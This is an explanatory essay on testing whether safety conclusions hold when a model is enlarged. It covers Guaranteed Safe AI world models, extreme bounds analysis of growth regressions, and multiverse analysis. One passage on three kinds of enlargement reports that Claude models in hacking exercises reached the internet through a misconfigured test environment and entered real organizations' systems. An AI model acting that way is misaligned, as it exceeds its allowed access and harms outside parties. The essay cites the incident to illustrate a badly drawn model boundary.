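# Testing whether safety conclusions survive enlarging the modeled system

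## What it means to enlarge the model behind a safety conclusion

Engineers and scientists often judge whether something is safe by studying a model, such as a set of equations, a simulation or a logical description, that keeps some features of the world and omits the rest. Their conclusion holds for the model, but whether it also holds for the world depends in part on what they left out. They can check by adding some of the missing features, repeating the analysis and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Economists do this with statistical models, climate scientists with simulations of the atmosphere, and nuclear engineers with estimates of accident rates. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause certain harms. The value of such a proof depends on how well its model matches the world.

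System dynamics, a method for simulating feedback in firms, cities and infrastructure, has called this check "boundary adequacy" since at least 1980. Zagonel and Corbet (2006), in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, sorted 24 tests from the field's literature, three of which concern the boundary. They check whether the model's behavior changes when the modeler relaxes assumptions about the boundary, whether the concepts that matter to the problem arise inside the model, and whether the policy recommendations change when the modeler extends the model. The third comes closest to a safety test, since "this is safe enough to run" is a recommendation.

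### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for AI systems with three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the AI system's environment and of how the system's outputs affect it. The *safety specification* states precisely what must not happen or must always hold. The *verifier* is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. For a self-driving car, the world model would describe other vehicles, pedestrians, roads and weather, and the specification might be a ranked set of traffic rules. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach among its research directions but cautions that sound models of this kind remain hard to build.

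The system's policy π is the rule that turns past observations and actions into a choice of next action. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, *m*), and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*). Because this number depends on the model as well as the policy, it may change when a larger model *m′* replaces *m*, even if the policy stays the same. A proof about *m* carries over to *m′* only if someone also proves a suitable relation between the two models.

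A safety conclusion about a model does not establish what happens outside the model. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding commitments between AI agents, the system records a payment as within budget, but that record does not rule out extra fees charged by the service.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. They add that the model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by their co-author Nora Ammann, defends the same position, arguing that the model's statements must be true but may be vague. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature.

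This is a reasonable standard, but it is hard to tell which factors are "relevant", because ruling out an omitted factor requires knowledge about it that the model does not contain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for error in the model explicitly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy with a proof of safety over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.001 that comes to about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. But the proof does not supply a value for ε. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British government research program in this area, Ammann (2026) expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit.

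### The inference

A model's *scope* consists of its variables, its processes, and its extent in space, time and number of parts. An *enlargement* is a change that adds to the scope, and an *omitted variable* is a factor that acts in the world but is absent from the model. Modelers might build M1, M2, M3 and so on, each with a larger scope, while holding the system and the specification fixed. If the safety conclusion is the same every time, it is a *stable conclusion*, and the run of unchanged results is a *plateau*. Someone might then infer that whatever is still missing does not matter.

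In this constructed example, a tank overflows at 10 m, the specification is that it never overflows, and engineers want to know how high the water will rise in a severe storm.

| Model | What it adds | Predicted peak |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Inflow, outflow and a valve that closes as the water rises | 7.0 m |
| M2 | Rain | 7.4 m |
| M3 | Evaporation | 7.3 m |
| M4 | Delay in the sensor that controls the valve | 7.5 m |
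| M5 | An upstream gate that opens in the same storm | 11 m |

The effects of rain, evaporation and a slow sensor, which an engineer standing beside the tank would think of, are a poor guide to the effect of the gate further up the valley. After M4 the case for safety looks good, because the largest change so far is 0.4 m and the remaining margin is 2.5 m. An overflow would take seven more omissions of that size, all raising the water level. The gate alone then raises it by 3.5 m, which is more than the margin.

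"The same every time" also needs a definition, because the predicted peak moved. In *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, Mass and Senge offer three criteria for whether a factor matters: whether including or omitting it changes the model's numbers, its mode of behavior (such as whether it oscillates), or the ranking of policies. Between M1 and M4, the numbers changed but the verdict did not. A safety claim depends on the verdict, though it would be careless to ignore numbers that drift toward the limit.

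*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, rejects the inference in its general form. It argues that adding detail moves the boundary of the model but doesn't establish that nothing consequential remains outside. The paper makes an exception where people have explicitly bounded both the relevant part of the world and what they want from the system. Similarly, Leonard Savage, the founder of Bayesian decision theory, thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", as Binmore (2017) recounts in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*.

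### Three kinds of enlargement

The most familiar way to enlarge a model is to add variables, such as rain in the tank example or the unrecorded fee in the payment example. Once the model contains fees, someone has to decide whether "within budget" covers them. If the specification changes along with the model, the results before and after the enlargement are about different properties.

Modelers can also add processes or detail. The sensor delay changes how the valve responds to water already in the tank, without adding any water. Omitting such processes or details has led to proofs whose conclusions did not hold for the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. A proof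 that treats memory as a reliable list of values cannot represent that event, however many software variables it includes. The missing process can also be human behavior. After a self-driving car builds up a good record over a million miles, human drivers may learn to drive more aggressively around it.

An enlargement of extent keeps the same kinds of parts but models them over a longer time, within a wider boundary or in greater numbers. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* describes a case where the boundary was drawn in the wrong place. In three of 141,006 reviewed test runs, Anthropic's Claude models were solving hacking exercises when they reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered the real systems of three organizations. Their instructions said they had no internet access. A safety argument that covered only the test environment would have missed this. The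 gate in the tank example is a mixed case because it adds a variable and also moves the model's boundary upstream.

These distinctions affect how much work an enlargement takes. *How to right-size your model*, a guide from the System Dynamics Society, separates a model's breadth from its level of aggregation and warns that doubling the number of variables may triple or quadruple the number of parameters to estimate. The distinctions also affect which enlargements can be tried. Ammann wants verification tools to handle continuous as well as discrete states, and software together with electronics and physical surroundings. Until they can, some enlargements are impossible to verify, and a plateau may only reflect the limit of the modeling language.

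Some errors remain no matter how much is added to a model. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) attributes a model's uncertainty to missing variables, omitted relations or incorrect structure. If M1 represents the tank's walls as vertical when they slope inward, M2 to M5 all contain the same mistake.

### Three designs for the test

Analysts can run a model for every combination of a list of optional variables. Four variables give 2⁴ = 16 models and twenty give 1,048,576, so the method suits models that take little compute, such as regressions.

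A *nested sequence*, in which each model contains the one before, needs only one new model per addition, so it is the usual choice when each run takes a lot of computation. But it tests the additions in only one order. Had the engineers added the gate to M1 before the storm, the gate would have stayed shut and the predicted peak would have remained 7.0 m. They could have concluded that the gate was harmless and left it out of later models.

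The remaining design compares *rival models*. Different teams build them on different principles, and no model contains another. Comparing them can expose a structural error, such as the sloping walls, that a nested sequence would pass from each model to the next. It is less useful for finding a factor that no team thought of.

### Estimates and universal claims

Much of the experience with these designs comes from fields that test estimates, such as "the effect of this policy on wages is positive". These estimates can hold even when the model omits a good deal, because a missing variable that shifts the figure a little does not change its sign. An economist who finds a positive effect in most reasonable models has learned something about how firmly the data support it.

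A safety proof usually claims that no reachable state is unsafe, so a single reachable unsafe state refutes it, even if every other state is safe. The tank's four optional factors can be combined in 16 ways. If their effects add up and the gate opens only in models that include the storm's rain, twelve combinations stay below the rim and four overflow. The average predicted peak is about 8.1 m, nearly 2 m below the rim. That would be reassuring as an estimate, but it doesn't show that the tank never overflows. The four combinations that overflow are those with both the storm and the gate, and the real valley has both.

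Bounds on probability fall in between. A claim that the yearly chance of overflow is below one in a million allows for some bad outcomes, but an omitted factor that operates in one storm out of a thousand can still make it false. Such a factor might barely affect an average over ordinary years.

### Why a reversal and a plateau carry different weight

When an enlargement reverses the conclusion, the modelers learn that the earlier verdict depended on leaving out the factor they just added. The reversal does not yet prove that the tank will overflow. M5 has more parameters than M4, and the engineers may have overestimated the flow through the gate, but they now have something specific to measure.

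A plateau can occur because the model omits nothing that would change the verdict, or because the modelers have not reached a decisive omission. Let *q* be the probability that the enlargements they tried would miss a decisive omission if there were one. If there is none, the verdict will stay the same, so by Bayes' rule a plateau multiplies the odds of a decisive omission by *q*. A search that would catch four such omissions in five has *q* = 0.2 and cuts the odds to a fifth. A search that would catch one in twenty has *q* = 0.95 and barely changes them. Because *q* depends on what the enlargements add as well as how many there are, ten from the wrong part of the world can lower the odds less than one from the right part.

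The inference therefore needs a further premise connecting the factors the modelers tried with those they did not. Mathematics occasionally provides it, as when a theorem shows that a property that holds up to a certain system size also holds at every larger size, or when the smaller model already allows every behavior of the larger one. Otherwise, the premise has to come from knowledge of the system. In Mass and Senge's procedure, the analyst looks for it by running a model with and without a link, then working out why the behavior changed or, if it barely changed, what else dominates it. If the tank had a spillway at 8 m that could carry off more water than the valley can deliver, the predicted peak would hold steady even with inflows nobody has modeled, including the gate. The engineers had four similar numbers from M1 to M4, but no comparable reason to expect the peak to hold with unmodeled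 inflows.

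## Extreme bounds analysis: trying every combination of doubtful variables

Economists can rarely run experiments on whole countries, so they often rely on regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding other measured factors fixed. The estimate may depend on which other factors the analyst includes. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that economists commonly fitted many models, perhaps thousands, and published the one or few they liked. Some papers showed how an estimate changed as variables were added or removed, but they covered a tiny fraction of the assumptions a reasonable person might make. Leamer wanted analysts to name a whole set of assumptions, report the full range of conclusions it allows, and withhold judgment if that range was too wide.

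To demonstrate, Leamer used murder rates in 44 American states in 1950. A regression that included every available variable on punishment, the economy and social conditions implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagree about what causes murder. Each keeps some variables in every regression and treats the rest as doubtful. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates each researcher could obtain for the change in murders per execution.

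| Researcher's view | Variables always kept | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment deters murder | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Murderers weigh costs against gains | Punishment, economic | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| An eye for an eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Poverty leads to murder | Economic | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Murder is a crime of passion | Economic, social | −17.32 | 4.10 |

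The first two researchers would conclude that executions deter murder, whichever doubtful variables they used, but the other three could find that executions increase it. Leamer judged any inference from these data too fragile to believe, even before considering that high crime might have led some states to adopt the death penalty.

### How the test works

Ericsson (2008), in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, a Federal Reserve paper, sets out the method with a regression of this form:

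*y* = β*x* + δ*w* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + *u*

Here *y* is the outcome and *x* is the *focus variable*, whose coefficient β the analyst wants to know. The *w* variables, which Ericsson calls "free", belong in every regression. The *z* variables are doubtful, and *u* is the part of *y* that the regression doesn't explain. Adding a doubtful variable enlarges the modeled system, and the conclusion under test is usually the sign of β.

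In the version most common today, the analyst fits a regression for each combination of doubtful variables and computes a roughly 95% confidence interval for β, which is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. The extreme bounds are the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit among all these intervals. If zero lies between the bounds, the result is *fragile*. Otherwise, it is *robust*.

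A constructed example uses data on 400 factories to test whether safety inspections reduce accidents. The doubtful variables are the age of the machinery, staff turnover and the amount of night work. Including or excluding each one gives 2³ = 8 regressions. Each regression estimates the change in yearly accidents per 1,000 workers for one more inspection a year.

| Doubtful variables included | Estimate | Minus two standard errors | Plus two standard errors |
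|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | −0.91 | 0.11 |
| Age | −0.67 | −1.25 | −0.09 |
| Turnover | −0.61 | −1.14 | −0.09 |
| Night work | −0.79 | −1.12 | −0.47 |
| Age, turnover | −0.99 | −1.61 | −0.38 |
| Age, night work | −1.19 | −1.56 | −0.83 |
| Turnover, night work | −1.04 | −1.37 | −0.72 |
| All three | −1.60 | −1.97 | −1.23 |

The extreme bounds are −1.97 and 0.11, so the result is fragile, although seven of the eight intervals lie entirely below zero. The exception is the regression with no doubtful variables. In this example, inspectors go more often to factories with old machines, high turnover and a lot of night work, and those factories also have more accidents. Leaving out all three variables therefore makes inspections look less useful than they are.

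Leamer's original method differs from this in two ways. It ignores the standard errors of the estimates, and it allows more kinds of restriction than dropping variables. Leaving out *z*₁ is the same as imposing the restriction γ₁ = 0. Leamer also allows restrictions such as γ₁ = 2γ₂ or γ₁ = −γ₃, and more generally any restriction that sets a linear combination of the doubtful coefficients to zero.

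Ericsson points out that an analyst could replace *z*₁ and *z*₂ with *z*₁ − *z*₂ and *z*₂ without losing any information, yet trying subsets of the new pair may give different bounds. Allowing every linear restriction removes this dependence on how the analyst defined the variables.

However, some of the restrictions make little sense. For the factories, Leamer's bounds are −2.49 and 0.49, while the eight estimates range only from −1.60 to −0.40. One restriction that gives a positive estimate, 0.36, replaces the three doubtful variables with a single index, machine age minus night work, with each measured in standard deviations. This index forces old machines and night work to have equal and opposite effects on accidents, even though both increase accidents in the example.

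### What happened to the growth regressions

The method became best known through studies of why some countries grow faster than others. Growth theory gives little guidance about which variables to include in a regression, and by the 1990s economists had reported dozens that were statistically significant in at least one.

In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, Levine and Renelt (1992) tested findings about what determines economic growth. They always included a country's initial income, investment rate, secondary school enrollment and population growth, and added as many as three other variables at a time. Only investment, initial income and secondary school enrollment came out as robust determinants of growth. Almost none of the indicators of government policy were robust. Some readers concluded that economists could learn nothing from such regressions.

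Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, argued that the test was too strict. A variable fails if even one regression gives an estimate with the wrong sign or an interval that contains zero, and this is almost bound to happen when enough regressions include enough overlapping variables. Sala-i-Martin started with 62 variables and included three of them in every regression: income, life expectancy and primary school enrollment, all in 1960. He tested each of the remaining 59 with every possible trio of the other 58, running 30,856 regressions per variable.

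One of the 59 variables passed the extreme bounds rule. Sala-i-Martin then used the whole distribution of estimates instead of just the extremes. For each regression, he calculated how much of the estimate's probability distribution lay on each side of zero, then averaged these shares over all the regressions, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. A variable counted as strongly related to growth if the average share on one side was at least 95%. Of the 59 variables, 21 passed this rule.

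Four of the 21 variables (civil liberties, revolutions and coups, mining, and war) fall below 95% when all regressions are weighted equally, because a few well-fitting regressions had dominated their averages. Sala-i-Martin notes that a good fit can be misleading, for instance when growth influences the variable that is supposed to explain it.

The original rule is so severe that initial income failed it in Sala-i-Martin's separate test, despite being significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions. The investment rate also failed, though it was significant in 97% of its regressions. Both variables had passed Levine and Renelt's test. The two studies used different data and different always-included variables, so the larger pool may not be the only reason for the change, but a variable's robustness clearly depends on the particular search. A researcher who had stopped after the first study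 would have seen a stable result for initial income, which the second study overturned.

Only the Confucian share of the population passed the extreme bounds rule, with a positive and significant coefficient in all 30,856 regressions. The cause of this result remains unknown, and Sala-i-Martin doubts that it is religion. The share is zero in most countries, so the variable mainly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia, and whatever made them grow could be producing the estimate.

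Researchers still use the method. Hosseinpour, Zarra-Nezhad and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Economic Growth in Developing Countries*, estimated nearly 11 million regressions.

### Objections to the bounds

The extreme bounds rule is less suited to safety than it first seems. It lets one bad case outweigh thousands of good ones, just as a single reachable unsafe state refutes a safety proof. But a reachable unsafe state is a real possibility, while the eight factory regressions are competing descriptions of the same factories, and most of them are wrong. The regression that made the result fragile may be one of the worst descriptions.

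Critics made a version of this point soon after Leamer's article. McAleer and Pagan, in an early version of *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, showed that Leamer's bounds depend on the data through a statistic that economists already used. The F-statistic measures how much worse a regression fits when the analyst drops a group of variables. Ericsson gives a formula for the bounds by the econometrician T. S. Breusch:

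(*b*₁ + *b*₀)/2 ± ½√(*D* × *q* × *F*)

Here *b*₁ is the estimate with all the doubtful variables, *b*₀ is the estimate with none, *q* is the number of doubtful variables, and *F* is the F-statistic for dropping them all. *D* is the increase in the squared standard error of the estimate from adding the doubtful variables, after adjusting for the better fit. So the bounds are wide when the doubtful variables explain a lot of the outcome and are correlated with the focus variable.

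In the factory example, *b*₁ is −1.60 and *b*₀ is −0.40, so the midpoint is −1.00. *D* is about 0.0121, *q* is 3 and *F* is about 245, which gives a half-width of 1.49. An analyst would normally keep the variables if *F* were above roughly 2.6. At 245 there is no serious case for dropping all three, but the high *F* also makes the bounds very wide.

McAleer and Pagan concluded that the bounds do not improve on traditional methods. They added that the analyst still has to choose which variables to call doubtful, so the method is arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. The published version (1985), written with Volker, argues that the extremes come from highly arbitrary restrictions on the model, such as the index of machine age minus night work. *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, a later response to the capital punishment work, applies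 the method to well-known economic models of demand, production and investment in education and skills. It argues that the results expose flaws in the method and do not discredit the idea that punishment deters.

Defenders of the approach can partly answer this criticism by excluding implausible regressions. Leamer and Herman Leonard proposed considering only estimates that fit the data nearly as well as the full regression does, and Clive Granger and Harald Uhlig proposed a similar cutoff based on how much of the outcome a regression explains. For the factories, such a rule would discard the regression with no doubtful variables, leaving only estimates well below zero. But such a rule judges the other regressions against the full one, so it works only if the full regression is itself a good description. Adding variables doesn't guarantee that, since some controls create bias.

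Ericsson asks whether robustness is related to whether the true model is among those the analyst tried. Suppose the focus variable has a true effect of 1, a doubtful variable has an effect of −3, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The correct regression includes both variables. With 100 observations, it gives an estimate near 1 and a standard error of about 0.12, which is strong evidence of a positive effect. The regression that omits the doubtful variable gives an estimate of about −0.5. Because the bounds, about −0.5 and 1, have opposite signs, the method labels a true and precisely measured effect fragile.

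Ericsson thinks the useful question is why the estimate changed. Here the full regression explains the change completely, because omitting the doubtful variable shifts the estimate by 0.5 × −3 = −1.5. An analyst who understands this has no reason to distrust the full regression. Mass and Senge similarly told simulation modelers to find out why a new link alters behavior.

### How often the method errs

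Nobody knows the true causes of economic growth, so real data can't be used to check how many of the method's conclusions are correct. Hoover and Perez (2004), in *Truth and Robustness in Cross-country Growth Regressions*, got around this by generating artificial data from causes they chose themselves. Hoover (2012) describes the experiment in *The Role of Hypothesis Testing in the Molding of Econometric Models*. Hoover and Perez took 36 variables for 107 countries from Levine and Renelt's data, picked 0, 3, 7 or 14 of them at random as the true causes, and generated growth rates from those causes plus random errors. They built 30 models for each number of causes and simulated each model 100 times, producing 12,000 datasets.

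They then compared three methods. The first was Levine and Renelt's extreme bounds. The second was a simplified form of Sala-i-Martin's rule, under which a variable fails if more than 5% of its intervals contain zero. The third was *general-to-specific* search, which starts with a regression on all the variables and removes the weak ones step by step, checking after each removal that the regression still passes a set of statistical tests.

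The second column of the table shows the share of irrelevant variables that each method wrongly accepted when there were true causes to find. The other columns show how often each method found the true causes, relative to an analyst who already knew the correct list and only had to estimate the coefficients. A value of 1 means the method found them as often as that analyst did.

| Method | Irrelevant variables accepted | 3 true causes | 7 true causes | 14 true causes |
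|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme bounds | Under 0.2% | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Simplified Sala-i-Martin rule | 26–29% | 0.77 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| General-to-specific | 4–5% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Extreme bounds analysis almost never accepted an irrelevant variable, but it also missed most of the true ones, and more as the number of true causes grew. With 14 causes, a regression with only a handful of variables omits most of them, so some estimates are badly biased. A "fragile" verdict in a complicated system is therefore weak evidence against an effect. A "robust" verdict was much stronger evidence for one in these simulations. The simplified Sala-i-Martin rule, by contrast, accepted more than a quarter of the irrelevant variables. Even the value of 1.10 reflects how permissive that rule is.

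General-to-specific search did best, but Hoover and Perez had helped to develop it, and the comparison suited it. The true causes were always among the 36 variables, so its starting regression always included them.

In *We Ran One Regression*, Hendry and Krolzig (2004) applied their own version of general-to-specific search to actual data on economic growth. They started from a single regression on 62 candidate variables and selected the same five as Hoover and Perez. By their calculation, chance alone would leave only one or two irrelevant variables in the final regression. But the calculation assumes that the starting regression contains the true process, which they write is hard to believe for economic growth.

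### Variables outside the pool

Extreme bounds analysis can also classify an effect with the wrong sign as robust when the true process lies outside the pool. Suppose again, using Ericsson's numbers, that the true effect is 1, but that nobody has measured the variable with the effect of −3. The only doubtful variable available is unrelated to anything else in the example, so the estimate is about −0.5 with or without it. In a large enough sample, the bounds are narrow and exclude zero, and the negative effect counts as robust. Every regression has the same bias, so adding a thousand more unrelated variables would produce more similar estimates without correcting the sign.

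This limits how much reassurance we can take from the simulations. A "robust" verdict was reliable in them when Hoover and Perez had put all the true causes in the pool. If nobody has measured a factor and no measured variable tracks it, the probability that the search misses it (*q* in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation) is close to 1, whether the analyst runs eight regressions or four million.

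Leamer recognized in 1983 that variables left out of an analysis could reverse its conclusion. An analyst studying crop yields might control for light, then add rainfall, temperature, soil depth and soil grade, and Leamer thought that a long enough list could make a reversal unlikely. But he admitted that no formal test can reveal "what inferential monsters lurk beyond our immediate field of vision."

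Leamer divided the uncertainty in an estimate into two parts. Sampling uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, while uncertainty about whether the model is wrong stays the same size, and the data contain no information about how large it is. Once the second part dominates, Leamer advised looking for a different kind of evidence, much as someone who has averaged enough ruler measurements of a coin should switch to a micrometer. Economists have since moved toward doing this. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2010) credits better research design, more than wider searches over control variables, with making empirical results more believable.

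Even a careful search depends on choices made before the first regression, including how to treat the data and which variables to consider. Sturm and de Haan (2005), in *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, found that treating outliers differently changed which variables were significant. Sala-i-Martin wanted variables measured close to 1960, so that growth over the following decades could not have influenced them. He left out corruption and bureaucratic quality because the available measures covered only 1985, by which time poor growth might have made both worse. This was sensible, but it meant that his four million regressions could not test whether corruption in 1960 would have changed the results.

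## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

Extreme bounds analysis varies which variables go into a regression and usually keeps the rest of the study fixed. But researchers also decide how to measure each concept, whom to exclude, how to treat outliers and what kind of model to fit, and any of these decisions can change the result. *Multiverse analysis* varies these decisions too. The method was named in psychology, and much of it was developed there. A *statistical specification* is one complete set of such decisions, from raw data to final estimate. The multiverse is the set of results from every specification the researchers consider reasonable.

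Only some of these choices enlarge the modeled system. Adding a control variable does, while a new rule for outliers only changes how the analyst treats data the model already covers. A multiverse analysis can therefore expose conclusions that depend on the analyst's habits as well as those that depend on a missing variable.

### Building the grid

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide for researchers in several disciplines, set out the procedure. Researchers first choose the result they want to test, such as the size of an effect. They then list every point at which they had to make a decision, and the defensible options at each. An option is defensible if it could pass peer review as part of the only analysis in a paper. Researchers find these options by reviewing published studies, consulting experts or asking independent teams how they would analyze the data.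 Short and colleagues give this example:

| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure the supposed cause | One questionnaire, an average of several, or a score for what several have in common | 3 |
| How to process the data | Two ways of handling outliers or missing answers | 2 |
| Which model to fit | A linear regression, one that allows curves, or one that allows for groups in the data | 3 |
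| How to estimate it | Least squares or maximum likelihood | 2 |

Multiplying the options gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications, and a conventional paper would report only one. The researchers remove combinations that make no sense. For example, a strict outlier rule may be reasonable by itself but leave too few people for a complicated model. They run the rest and report the spread of results. Short and colleagues recommend publishing the grid in advance, since researchers could otherwise drop specifications after seeing the results.

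The term "multiverse analysis" comes from Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel (2016), who reanalyzed a study reporting that the link between women's fertility and outcomes such as political attitudes depends on whether they are in a relationship. According to Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman's *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Steegen and colleagues mainly varied how they processed the data, using options from the original researchers' earlier papers. This gave between 120 and 210 specifications.

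Gelman, who worked on both papers, thought the exercise showed that not much could be concluded from the study. It also drew attention to poor measurement. The study divided fertility into two categories when it could have used a continuous scale, and its question about relationships had ambiguous answers. Fixing those problems would have improved the evidence more than running more specifications on the same data.

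### A significance test for the whole curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a related method that uses a *specification curve*, a chart of all the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each one to show which choices produced it. If the estimates at one end all share a mark, that choice is probably why they are so low or high.

Specification-curve analysis includes a significance test for the curve as a whole. Analysts can't treat 36 results as 36 separate studies, because all of them use the same people. Instead, they compare the curve with curves from data in which they have removed the effect. The comparison uses the median estimate, the share of significant results, or the average *z* value (an estimate divided by its standard error).

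In a hypothetical analysis, students who took a training course score significantly higher on a test under 30 of 36 specifications. The analysts randomly shuffle the records of who took the course, so that any remaining link with the scores is due to chance, and rerun all 36 specifications. They do this 1,000 times. If 12 of the shuffles produce 30 or more significant gains, the p-value is 12/1,000 = 0.012. The test accounts for the overlap among specifications because each shuffled dataset goes through the same 36.

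A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the effect is zero in every specification. It doesn't show which specifications are right, or that the course caused the gain. Suppose keener students took the course and would have scored higher anyway. Shuffling the records also breaks the link between keenness and taking the course, so the real curve would show a gain and the shuffled curves would not. The p-value would be small even if the course had no effect. If nobody recorded keenness, no specification in the grid can correct for it.

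### Sorting the choices

The method treats the options at each decision as equally reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers rarely check whether they are. Two options may measure a concept with different accuracy, estimate different effects, or give estimates of different precision. Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions accordingly:

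- In a *Type E* decision, theory and evidence indicate that the options are practically equivalent, so all of them belong in the grid.
- In a *Type N* decision, some options are known to be better than others. The worse ones should stay out, or go into a separate analysis if they answer a different question.
- In a *Type U* decision, the researchers don't know whether the options are equivalent or which is better. They should explore the options separately and avoid pooling the results.

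Accuracy of measurement shows why this matters. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that is signal and not noise. If *k* similar measures each have reliability *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of their average:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Four measures with a reliability of 0.36 each therefore have a combined reliability of 0.69. The same formula can estimate the reliability of a single item from that of a full questionnaire. A 2019 study by Orben and Przybylski of teenagers' well-being and digital technology use used a 25-item questionnaire with a reliability of about 0.80, which implies about 0.14 for a single item. A true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.18 with the full questionnaire and 0.07 with one item. According to Del Giudice and Gangestad, the study's grid contained more than 15,000 shortened versions of such measures.

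Defensible options may not be equivalent. Short and colleagues give the example of a test in which people must detect a signal. Some researchers score it by the share of correct answers, while others correct for a person's tendency to answer "yes". Both scores are common in published work, but they measure different things. Short and colleagues would keep both in a study of why published results disagree, but might separate them in a test of one particular effect.

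Not everyone accepts that different options can be equivalent, since any change in processing alters the data at least slightly. Rohrer and colleagues worry more about practicality, because social scientists are often unsure what causes what, so Type U decisions will be common, and each one adds another set of analyses to run and read. Researchers who haven't published their plan could also call options equivalent when doing so favors their result.

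### How padding hides an effect

A few poor options can weaken most of the specifications in a grid. Five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications. If each decision has one best option, only one specification in 32 (3%) uses the best option every time. With three options per decision, the share falls to one in 243 (0.4%). The median result then mostly reflects analyses that a careful researcher would have rejected.

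Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Four blood markers measured inflammation, three of them moderately well and one badly. To imitate a mechanical multiverse, they combined 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. They then built two small grids by judging each decision on its merits. Both used two combinations of markers and three outlier rules, and they differed only in how they treated fatigue.

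| Grid | Specifications | Range of estimates | Median | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,216 | −0.16 to 0.25 | 0.01 | 27% |
| Fatigue left out | 6 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.15 | All |
| Fatigue controlled for | 6 | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.02 | None |

Across the large grid, the effect seems close to zero and unstable. It appears in all six specifications without fatigue, though at somewhat less than 0.20 because the markers are imperfect.

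Controlling for fatigue changes the result because inflammation and depression both cause fatigue in the simulation. A variable that two others both cause is called a *collider*. Among people who are equally tired, those with little inflammation are more likely to be depressed, since something else must explain their tiredness. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a spurious negative association, which here cancels the real effect. Half of the 16 sets of control variables included fatigue.

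Both small grids are plateaus, but one of them gives the wrong answer. An analyst who believed that inflammation causes fatigue and that fatigue causes depression would control for fatigue to isolate inflammation's direct effect on depression. All six results would then put that effect at about zero. The analyst can't tell from the data which causal account is right, because both predict the same pattern of associations among the measured variables. Del Giudice and Gangestad conclude that the analyst needs better theory or further evidence, such as an experiment.

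### How padding makes a result look robust

Poor options can also create false agreement. Suppose a study can measure its outcome in two ways and finds an effect with only the first. Half of the specifications then support the effect. If the researchers add four slight variants of the first measure, the share rises to five in six, although they have learned nothing new. Ten outlier rules that all remove the same few people would leave the share unchanged but multiply the number of specifications by ten, making the search look more thorough than it was.

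Short and colleagues warn that specifications that share influential choices can produce nearly identical datasets, so their agreement may reflect this overlap. They recommend measuring how similar the processed datasets are and reporting this with the results. If a finding holds across 1,000 specifications but 990 of them use almost the same data, the agreement is only weak evidence that the finding is robust.

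The share of specifications that support a result is therefore not the probability that the result is true. Rohrer and colleagues discuss an alternative that treats any result from a justified specification as possible, however rare it is in the grid. Like the extreme bounds rule, this lets one result outweigh many others, so it works only if the specification behind that result is justified, and researchers often disagree about that.

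### What the results can establish

Rohrer and colleagues think the method works best for examining and criticizing a study, by showing other reasonable ways to analyze the data and the results they would have given. It can also be persuasive if nearly every specification supports the same conclusion. Rohrer used it in 2017 to argue that birth order has little effect on narrow personality traits such as willingness to take risks. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference.

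A multiverse analysis won't persuade readers who reject its choice of specifications. Orben and Przybylski concluded from their specifications that any association between digital technology and teenagers' well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of those choices, built their own specification curve from the same three datasets, and found a substantial negative association for girls' use of social media. Both teams produced many results, but they were answering somewhat different questions.

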